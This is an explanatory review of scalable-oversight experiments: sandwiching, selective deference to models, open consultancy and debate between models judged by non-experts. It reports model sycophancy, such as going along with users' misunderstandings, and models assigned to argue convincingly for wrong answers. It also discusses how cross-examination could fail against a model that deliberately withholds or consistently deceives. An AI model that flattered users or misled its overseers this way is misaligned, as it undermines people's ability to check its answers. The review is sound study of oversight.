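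Other participants turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, resetting after each one. If the model called two incompatible options true, they knew it was unsure. One participant found that this also kept the model from "inventing plausible context to sell the answer to me". It also helped to ask the model to show its steps, much as in the best-of-20 setting.

On QuALITY, participants had less time, used about six messages per question and hardly ever reset. They mostly used the model as a search tool. They checked its quotations against the story and searched the story for distinctive words from its other replies, such as "radium gun". Once they had confirmed a fact, they built it into the next question, for example by asking why a character was not at a party instead of whether he was there. The model was much less useful for questions of interpretation, where it tended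 to invent things or rely on weak hints in the text.

Participants got some of these strategies from the instructions, which suggested asking for quotations, asking for the best arguments for and against each option, and resetting often.

Resets mattered because the model seldom contradicted itself. After making a mistake, it kept its later replies consistent with that mistake. Yet it gave way easily when a user corrected it, which helped when the user was right, but it often went along with users' misunderstandings too. Its agreement was therefore poor evidence that an answer was true, since it might only be repeating its own earlier claim or the user's. A reset clears the model's earlier claims, but keeping the user's beliefs from influencing it requires neutral questions, and a non-expert may not notice that a question contains a false assumption.

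Later researchers have studied this habit as sycophancy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices who use language models to solve machine-learning problems, argues that sycophancy is especially harmful to novices, who often struggle to ask good questions, pick out the relevant parts of a reply and check whether the reply is correct.

Good questioning can also fail without any sycophancy. One MMLU question asks which style of leadership got the most work out of participants in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The correct answer is authoritarian leadership. A participant asked for background, reset the conversation, asked whether the hands-off style had produced the most work, reset again, and asked the same about the authoritarian style. The model rejected both and favoured democratic leadership, so the participant chose that. The last reply ranked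 "participative" leadership above the democratic kind, although an earlier one had put the democratic group first. Noticing this would not have led the participant to the right answer, because cross-examination exposes uncertainty and the model consistently rejected the authoritarian style.

### Four people and 100 questions

Each result comes from four people, because Bowman and colleagues excluded the strongest participant on each task. Working alone, one had scored 84% on MMLU, where the other four averaged 57%, and one had scored 89% on QuALITY, where the others averaged 49%. Both scored higher than the model did in its best setting. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but they thought it more likely that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

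The exclusions make sense for a sandwiching experiment, since a person who outperforms the model is not a non-expert overseer of it. With all five people included, the average score without the model would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The paper does not give the excluded participants' scores with the model, so readers can't tell how chatting with it affected their performance. The researchers acknowledge that dropping strong participants makes it harder to see cases where the model's help fails.

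The small number of questions leaves a lot of uncertainty too. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ independent questions is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 75.4% on 100 questions, this gives an error of 4.3 points. Four people answered each question, so there were about 400 answers. If those answers were all independent, the error would be 2.2 points. But they aren't, because a question that is hard for one person tends to be hard for the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating several answers to one question as independent. The real error is between the two figures.

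With the larger error, the 95% interval for a person using the model runs from about 67% to 84% on MMLU and from about 69% to 85% on QuALITY. Both intervals start just above the model's best scores, which were 65.6% on MMLU and 66.9% on QuALITY. The model's scores are more precise because the researchers tested it on the full validation sets (2,086 questions for QuALITY).

So the lead over the model is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. By the stricter measure, the share of the gap recovered on MMLU is 40%, but it could be from about 6% to 75% with the larger error, or from 23% to 57% with the smaller one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that error bars calculated this way are usually too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, so perhaps these ranges should be wider.

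These calculations only account for chance in which questions came up, but the result also depends on who took part. All eight remaining participants scored above 71% with the model, so each beat the model's best setting, and the effect did not come from one gifted person. However, the same company selected and trained all eight, so they may not resemble other non-experts.

Question order also weakens the comparison between people with and without the model, because participants answered all the assisted questions first. Bowman and colleagues point out that any learning would therefore raise the unassisted scores and make the model look less useful. Tiredness or boredom would have the opposite effect, and participants earned no bonus for correct answers.

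Results on QuALITY hint that Bowman's participants did not do their best without the model. Pang's team gave five paid readers only 45 seconds with each story and a bonus for every correct answer, and their majority vote was right on about half of the questions. Bowman's unassisted participants had five minutes, and their majority vote was also right on half. The two groups differed in other ways, but one would expect four extra minutes to help. If the participants were not doing their best without the model, the measured gain over the person alone is too large, but the gain over the model alone is unaffected.

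### The limits and what survives them

Bowman and colleagues gave six reasons not to conclude that chat would be good enough to oversee more capable systems. Two were that they had revealed answers and excluded two people. A third was that participants were confident in wrong answers, which makes the method unfit for high-stakes use. A fourth was that the test was unrealistic, because the multiple-choice questions were unambiguous and the model was not trained further on what people drew out of it. A fifth was that the model was familiar with questions of this kind.

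The remaining reason is that chat only reveals what a model will state when asked. The model may contain more knowledge than that, which other incentives or direct study of its internals might bring out. This is probably the most serious limit for future systems. The participant in the Lewin example could not find out whether the model had the right answer stored somewhere, and more chat might not help with a system that deliberately withheld an answer.

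Later research has supported the finding that models can help people answer questions beyond their own knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to language models had over 17% accuracy on difficult biology tasks, compared with about 5% for novices with only ordinary internet access.

The lead over the model alone has not been replicated as reliably. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) was a much larger study in which 650 online workers answered MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and some in conversation with a model. On the mathematics questions, people with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. With a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, people with the model did about as well as the model alone. Chang's team suggest that users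 lose accuracy by asking the model questions less clearly than a standard test does, and gain some back by spotting its mistakes. A weaker model makes more mistakes to spot. The 2022 assistant got more than two in five MMLU questions wrong when asked plainly, so its weakness may partly explain why people could improve on it.

The tactics alone do not seem to be enough either. Recchia and colleagues later taught them to 192 people, who scored 71% on questions where the model alone scored 75%.

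The improvement that people achieved is also only weak evidence that the 2022 model was misaligned, in the sense of being able to give better answers than it did. On MMLU, some of that improvement could have come from the people's own knowledge, a possibility that Recchia and colleagues raised when they reanalysed the transcripts. Better evidence is that the model's MMLU score rose from 57.2% to 65.6% without human help when it had five solved examples and a choice among 20 lines of reasoning.

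The experiment also achieved its main purpose, which was to show that researchers could study oversight with existing question sets and ordinary models. Chat was only a starting point. A year later, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) presented debate between models before a human judge as the team's main line of research. QuALITY was still the main test, but the judges could now see only short excerpts of the story, chosen by the debaters.

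## Did the non-experts oversee the model or defer to it?

A person working with a model can score higher than either would alone without catching any errors, by answering the questions they already know the answers to and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Recchia and colleagues suggest that this strategy produced some of the gains on MMLU in the 2022 experiment. Such a gain comes from the person's own knowledge, so it shrinks as models improve and disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

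### What selective deference would score

Neither Recchia's team nor Bowman's calculated how well this strategy would have done, but the published scores are enough for a rough estimate. If a person knows a share $k$ of the answers, and the model is right on a share $m$ of the remaining questions, the strategy scores

$$k + (1-k)\,m.$$

On MMLU, people alone knew about 43% of the answers, once lucky guesses are set aside. The simplest assumption is that the model does as well on the other 57% as it does overall. The plain model, at 57.2%, then gives $0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572$, or about 76%. The same sum works for QuALITY and for the confidence-weighted votes:

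| | Known without the model | Prediction, plain model | Prediction, model's best setting | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, average person | 43% | 76% | 80% | 75.4% |
| QuALITY, average person | 31% | 72% | 77% | 76.8% |
| MMLU, weighted vote | 55% | 81% | 84% | 78.0% |
| QuALITY, weighted vote | 33% | 73% | 78% | 86.0% |

The average participant scored almost exactly what they would have scored on MMLU by selectively deferring to the plain model, so the questioning, resetting and cross-examination may have added nothing to their score.

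But the predictions are probably too high, because questions that are hard for people tend to be hard for models too. Suppose the plain model correctly answered 70% of the questions that people already knew. To average 57.2%, it must then have correctly answered only about 48% of the others, which lowers the prediction from 76% to 70%. In that case, participants gained about 5 points in some other way, perhaps by questioning the model well. People also sometimes keep a wrong answer because they are sure of it, which lowers the prediction further. So selective deference could explain most of the gain on MMLU, but we can't conclude from the scores that it explains all of it.

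The QuALITY results are better evidence of oversight. Recchia and colleagues think selective deference would have helped little there, because participants had no time to read the story and so knew few answers for certain. When participants used the model, their vote scored 86.0%, 8 points above even the higher prediction. Pooled knowledge can't explain this, since voting barely helped the same people when they worked without the model. Some of the gain may come from averaging out the model's random mistakes, because four people asked it the same thing in different words. With 100 questions, the vote's score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Still, participants compared the model's quotations with the story, which is a real check on its answers.

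### What the transcripts show

Recchia and colleagues obtained the 2022 transcripts and compared conversations that ended in right answers with those that ended in wrong ones. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. (The average of about 11 in the original paper probably includes the model's replies.) Each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a right answer, and accuracy was highest when participants didn't consult the model at all. People who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. The difference in message counts was larger when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model, with an average of 3.6 messages before a right answer and 5.8 before a wrong one. On QuALITY, conversation length was not significantly related to accuracy in either experiment.

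This fits selective deference, since people don't need to consult the model when they know the answer and need only a short conversation when they defer to it. If cross-examining the model had caused the success, one might expect long conversations to give better results.

However, hard questions could produce the same pattern. Participants keep asking when a reply is unclear, so conversations run longer on questions that both the person and the model find difficult. Even if cross-examination raised accuracy on those questions from 50% to 65%, for example, it would still be lower than accuracy on the easy ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare the model's solo answer with the participant's final answer on each question, and count how often participants rejected wrong answers and how often they rejected right ones.

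### Chat on questions that people could not already answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment in which prior knowledge could help very little. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants alone scored 55%, barely above chance. They then chatted with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was right on exactly three of each person's four questions when asked directly. Guided by the tactics from 2022, participants typically spent about 7 minutes on a question.

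Half of the participants only chatted with the model and scored 69%, significantly below the model's 75%. The other half first read the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. A planned comparison found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. In an unplanned analysis, participants who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong, which is where oversight matters, but this result needs confirmation.

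A score of 55% on two-option questions implies knowing about 10% of the answers and guessing the rest. If the participants had overruled the model only when they knew the answer, they would have scored about 78%. They scored lower because they also rejected many of its right answers, about 18% judging by their overall score. Recchia and colleagues report 72 cases in which a participant answered correctly although the model's direct answer was wrong. Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model got wrong, so they corrected 38% of its wrong answers, fewer than guessing would have corrected.

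With two options, each rejected wrong answer gains a point and each rejected right answer loses one. When the model is right three times out of four, overseers have to be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, or they would do better to copy everything. These participants were about twice as likely. If they had kept the same rates, they would have beaten any model that was right less than about two thirds of the time. The 2022 assistant was in that range on MMLU, which supports the idea that its weakness left people room to improve on it. (Its questions had four options, though, so rejecting a wrong answer did not by itself supply the right one.)

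Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 12 others, the participant learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules or apparently clicked the wrong option. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the right answer together from several replies. Those 40 conversations show real oversight, but they account for only about one in five of the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues add that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver or a model whose false beliefs are consistent.

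### Twenty minutes of research

In the main experiment, overseers had more time, better pay and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers, who answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. The researchers reworded the law and surgery questions so that overseers could not find the answers by searching for the text.

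For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer with step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4, which the researchers described as correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants updated their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools, and gave a final verdict.

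Half of them also received six research questions from GPT-4, ranked by priority, to help them check its answer. In one Lojban example, the two translations differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 wrote that the first means "cry" and the second "scream", and gave high priority to looking up both.

The guidance didn't help. People who received it scored 73% and people without it 74%. Scores varied so little between people that any benefit on these questions could be only about one percentage point. In the first wave of 67 people, the group with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. In the second wave, Recchia and colleagues paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer and made other changes to the instructions, and the difference disappeared.

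GPT-4's guidance was part of the problem. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked experts which of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The experts approved only 39% of them, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Every set contained at least one useful question, but participants had no way to know which.

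A comparison with ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer suggests how much the others deferred. Recchia and colleagues report that these ten also averaged 73%, but their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer seems to have pulled strong and weak participants towards the same score, close to the model's own 75%. Ten people are too few to be sure, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign them at random.

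### Why checking made people surer of wrong answers

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Two biases may contribute. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and to pay too little attention to signs that it isn't. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports what one already believes.

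The participants' own explanations are consistent with both oversight and deference. Many treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One participant who could not follow the legal material wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

People can reasonably become more confident in an answer after searching for errors and finding none. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose a contradiction in 30% of wrong answers and appear to expose one in 5% of right answers. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence to 80%, and someone who finds one should lower it to 33%. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 66%. Participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they were not weighing the evidence properly. Some may have come to trust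 the model while they searched, which would be a delayed form of deference.

Recchia and colleagues worry that the same bias could arise without anyone showing the overseer an answer. If a company asks evaluators whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it says it is aligned, the evaluators know what the model claims, and its record on other questions may make them more likely to believe it. An experiment that hides the model's preferred answer would miss this effect.

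They also think the failures provide little evidence about whether scalable oversight can work in general. They tested simple forms of help on two-option questions, some participants may have made little effort, and stronger protocols or more expert judges might suffer less from confirmation bias.

### Open consultancy as the baseline

In the main experiment, the group without guidance received open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it chose. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger argued in *Open consultancy* (2024) that other protocols should have to outperform open consultancy. Researchers had usually compared debate with consultancy in which the model argues for a randomly assigned answer. This is a weak baseline because a judge who always trusts the consultant is right only half the time.

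In Roger's version, the model is trained to pick an answer and justify it. A non-expert estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and the model receives that estimate as its reward. After training, people use whatever answer the model picks. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, choosing them earns more reward, so even a model inclined to mislead people learns to choose them.

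The trained model can also become more accurate than the person who trained it. Suppose the judge reads only Spanish, the evidence is in many languages, and the model has no information about this limitation. The judge is convinced whenever a Spanish quotation supports the right answer and is undecided otherwise. Arguing for the right answer sometimes convinces the judge and never counts against the model, so the model learns to do it on every question, including those where the judge can't read any of the evidence.

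Recchia and colleagues used a simpler version without this training, in which a person reads the model's argument and decides. Kenton's team also used the simpler version, as Roger noted in a comment on the forum version of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Training would probably make open consultancy harder to beat, but the protocols Recchia's team tested did not beat even the untrained version.

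Two researchers who work on debate raised objections under Roger's essay. One defended random assignment as a way to compare protocols. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can reach 90% accuracy "while not supervising it at all", which leaves little room to show that one protocol gives the judge more information than another. The other doubted that true answers are easier to defend when the judge lacks expertise. A layperson might accept a consultant's plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational, or one that it is irrational. Roger agreed that open consultancy fails when models can argue equally well for right and wrong answers. In that case a hostile model can choose the wrong answer every time, whereas random assignment would still make it argue for the right one half the time.

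The random-assignment baseline therefore helps to measure how much a judge learns from a protocol, while the open-consultancy baseline shows whether the protocol is worth using instead of asking the model and reading its reasons.

Copying every answer also scores higher as models improve, from 75% with a model that is right 75% of the time to 99% with one that is right 99% of the time, though it never detects an error. It also becomes harder for real oversight to score higher than copying. On questions with two options, overseers of a 90% accurate model must be more than 9 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and overseers of a 99% accurate model more than 99 times as likely. An overseer who caught half of a 99% accurate model's errors but rejected 1% of its right answers would score slightly below someone who copied every answer. They would still be the better overseer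 if the errors they caught were the dangerous ones. Experiments should therefore report accuracy separately for the questions the model got right and those it got wrong.

### When people improve on the model

The same difficulty occurs outside sandwiching. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The deficit was small ($g = -0.23$), and people with AI still did clearly better than people alone ($g = 0.64$). Here $g$ is Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

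The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse ($g = -0.54$). Two tasks from one set of experiments, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, illustrate this:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
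| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The hotel figures are almost the same as those from Recchia's chat experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A sandwiching experiment always starts with a model that outperforms its overseers, so one should expect a loss on this evidence. However, results varied widely between experiments, and most asked people to choose from fixed options after seeing the AI's suggestion. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

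In a paper for a 2026 conference, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published experiment in which an oversight protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, is the nearest to a counterexample. People recruited online checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and people working alone averaged 75.1%. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as a measure of its confidence. They accepted its rating when confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people.

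People who saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected raised the overall accuracy to 91.3%, significantly better than accepting every AI rating. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, much as in open consultancy, they did better than unaided people where the AI was right but significantly worse where it was wrong. Seeing only the evidence helped people where the AI was right and did no harm where it was wrong.

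But the researchers had found the part of the task where people were better, so this is not quite a success at overseeing a stronger model. On the 280 difficult sentences, a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The method also depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. The published figures imply that about 125 of its roughly 236 errors came with high confidence, so no person saw them. After more practice, people did as well without the evidence, and showing them the AI's verdicts, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate.

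The approach did not carry over well to other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it with more than 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. Sending the model's less confident answers to people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right, and people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

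Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%, so the team met the usual standard of beating both of its members. But people improved by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where they were wrong, so most of the gain came from accepting good suggestions rather than from catching errors.

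Other recent results are also mixed. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques. CriticGPT helped individual people, but they did not outperform the model alone. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. This comparison is with the judges' own earlier beliefs, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better by accepting the AI's preferred answer.

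*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviewers checking whether cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a court can enter when a defendant doesn't respond. The AI assistant outperformed unaided reviewers on every requirement, but reviewers who used it did better than both the assistant alone and unaided reviewers on most requirements. They accepted some of the assistant's mistakes but caught most of them. Its recommendations were probably easier to check because each covered one requirement rather than the whole case.

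## Does debate between models help non-expert judges?

Debate is also meant to give people smaller things to check, since the judge only has to settle the points on which the two models still disagree. In experiments with human judges, debate ranged from no benefit to a lead of about 10 points over a single adviser, but the single adviser in those experiments had to argue for a wrong answer half the time.

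### How debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a person judges which model gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each model benefits from exposing the other's errors. After training, users could take a model's opening answer without running the debate, because the model would have learned to give answers it can defend.

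Suppose a judge has to say why a botanist burns down her greenhouse in a story the judge has not read. One debater claims that she was destroying a poisonous plant. The other claims that she was hiding a failed experiment, and quotes a line about inspectors who would land at dawn. The first replies that the inspectors had already received a report of the failure a month earlier. The second objects that this report was about the wheat fields. They now disagree only about whether the report covered the greenhouse, and the first debater quotes the sentence in which it lists every greenhouse bed as lost. The judge can settle that point without reading the story or forming a view of the botanist's character.

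The full case for either answer might contain dozens of points, each with its own objections and replies, but a debate follows only one line of argument through them. Irving and colleagues argue that this line is good evidence about the rest if both debaters are strong, because each would have chosen a better one if it existed.

Counting the primes below a large number $x$ shows how much work debate can save the judge. One debater states how many primes there are below $x$ and how many below $x/2$. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent points to that half. The debater splits that half again, and the process repeats. For $x$ equal to one billion, about 30 splits lead to a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and whether that number is prime.

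In principle, a judge who can only do quick calculations (those in polynomial time) could use debate to decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this result as an analogy, because the proof assumes perfect play, which they don't expect from real models.

"AI safety via debate" depends on the central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The paper treats this as an empirical question and tests it with a toy experiment in which debaters revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier, which acted as the judge. It also notes that debate fails if the debaters can lie about evidence the judge can't check, such as the result of a hidden coin flip.

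In a sandwiching experiment, the debater assigned the wrong answer supplies the misleading arguments, and how misleading they are depends on how well the model lies.

### Judges who could look at the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a minimal form of debate, with people as the debaters, in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers to questions about QuALITY stories and choose up to three supporting extracts. Then 194 online workers judged the answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with the extracts, or with both the extracts and the arguments.

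On the half of the questions with the most tempting wrong options, workers scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts, and 71.7% with the extracts and arguments. The extracts also helped on the other questions, and adding the arguments again did not. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

The writers had worked independently, so neither side answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and allowed five minutes per judgment. The judges scored 72.2% after reading both rounds and 74.8% with only the story and extracts. When the researchers rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the scores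 were 64.7% and 66.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

### Judges who could see only quotations

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave the judge no access to the story. Their 19 participants, all at New York University, took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 of them were on its debate team. The researchers used hard QuALITY questions with two answer options, and left out those that could be answered from a sentence or two of the story. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round.

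In the comparison arm, the judge talked to one consultant, who had twice as much space and defended a randomly assigned answer. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies ($p = 0.04$). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds rather than 4.0, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Michael's team estimated that even people who had read the story would score about 92.5%, because a few questions were ambiguous or had faulty answer keys.

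Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of the consultant.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers added the consultancy arm four months after they started collecting debates, and the pool of participants changed over that time. Some of the judges were members of the research team. Judges also learned the right answer after every session, which users of a real system could not do.

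Michael and colleagues then replaced the human debaters with GPT-4 and found no benefit from debate. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 debaters quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters and often repeated earlier quotations. Assigning a model to argue for a wrong answer also does not guarantee a convincing case. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were 87% accurate when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% accurate when it argued for the right one.

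Khan, Hughes and colleagues had more success with model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model selected the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and software again verified quotations. The researchers trained 30 people as judges and dropped the weaker ones. The remaining 21 worked through 47 test questions without feedback.

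The judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the two options. Debate's lead over consultancy was significant both when judges could ask the models questions and when they only read a transcript. Asking questions did not make judges more accurate with debate.

Judges who read debate transcripts were also usually right when they were confident. They were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their judgments, and 94% of those were right. In the 2022 chat experiment, by contrast, most errors in the MMLU vote were made with maximum confidence. Michael's judges were less well calibrated, since they were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

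Khan and colleagues put the accuracy of people who can read the story at 89% or more. Unaided judges scored 60%, so debate closed at most 97% of the gap between the two groups, and only 70% if people who can read the story would answer every question correctly. But in the same paper's tests with model judges, a model that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. The questions may not have been exactly the same, but a person who copied that model's answers would probably have been more accurate than the people who judged the debates.

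In both studies, many of the errors in debates happened because the honest debater missed or misused evidence. That might become less common as debaters improve, but Michael's team acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too.

### Judges with opinions of their own

The experiments with unfamiliar science-fiction stories could not test whether debate overcomes prior beliefs, because hardly anyone has an opinion about such stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds using reference sources,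 or a single copy argued for a randomly assigned verdict.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The sceptics improved under both protocols, and their final scores (69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy) did not differ significantly. Most of debate's lead came from mainstream judges, who rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate but fell from 63.4% to 56.0% with consultancy. A single consultant could mislead these judges about particular claims even though their general views were closer to the science.

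### Scientific claims with no text to quote

Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger debater, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on questions where laypeople lack knowledge rather than access to a text. Their study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, involved 507 people in five experiments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten technologies they expected few people to know well, including exascale supercomputers and "mirror" molecules, which are mirror images of the molecules in living things.

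In the main experiment, each participant chose which of two statements was true, read one three-round debate about them and chose again. Participants had agreed not to look anything up. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government had paid for research into such flights and given up. The debater defending the false statement denied that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner and argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The other cited Concorde's commercial service.

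Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% ($p = 0.028$). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it did not change significantly (from 51.3% to 48.8%). Average confidence rose more with consultancy (from 57% to 73%) than with debate (from 58% to 68%).

The researchers balanced the participants' starting beliefs. About half of the participants in each arm held a false general belief about the technology, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed, and the researchers randomly dropped some responses where one side was too large. This let them test whether debate corrects false beliefs and whether it damages true ones. But because of the balancing, the starting scores don't show what a typical group of laypeople knows, and a group with fewer false beliefs would have had less to correct.

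The improvement was significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6% was not clearly better than a coin toss, since the standard error with 92 judgments is about 5 points. People who began with the false general belief improved the most, from 20% to 44%, but were still wrong more often than right. The debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by 9 points with a standard error of nearly 8, which is too uncertain to show that debate beats consultancy on these questions. The answer key is weaker than in most sandwiching experiments because the team drew the true statements from reliable sources but had no domain experts check them.

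Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one aspect of a technology and then answered a question about a different aspect. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, close to the final score in the main experiment. The result was not significantly above chance, so it is only weak evidence that the benefit transfers.

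Combining judgments gave the best scores. The researchers sorted 216 people from three of the experiments, after the fact, into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a separate analysis of people who discussed the question live in small groups after a debate, average confidence rose from 66% to 71%, but accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%.

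Weaker models were less reliable judges of the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was not quite significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so the debates gave them little new information. The team also instructed models to start from true or false general beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed.

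### Why the results differ

There is only weak evidence that debate length explains why Parrish's results differ from later ones, though Parrish's judges read only one or two rounds and most later judges read about three. Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds with model judges and got the best accuracy after one or two. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. Human judges may need a little longer, since a quarter of the wrong verdicts in Michael's debates came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

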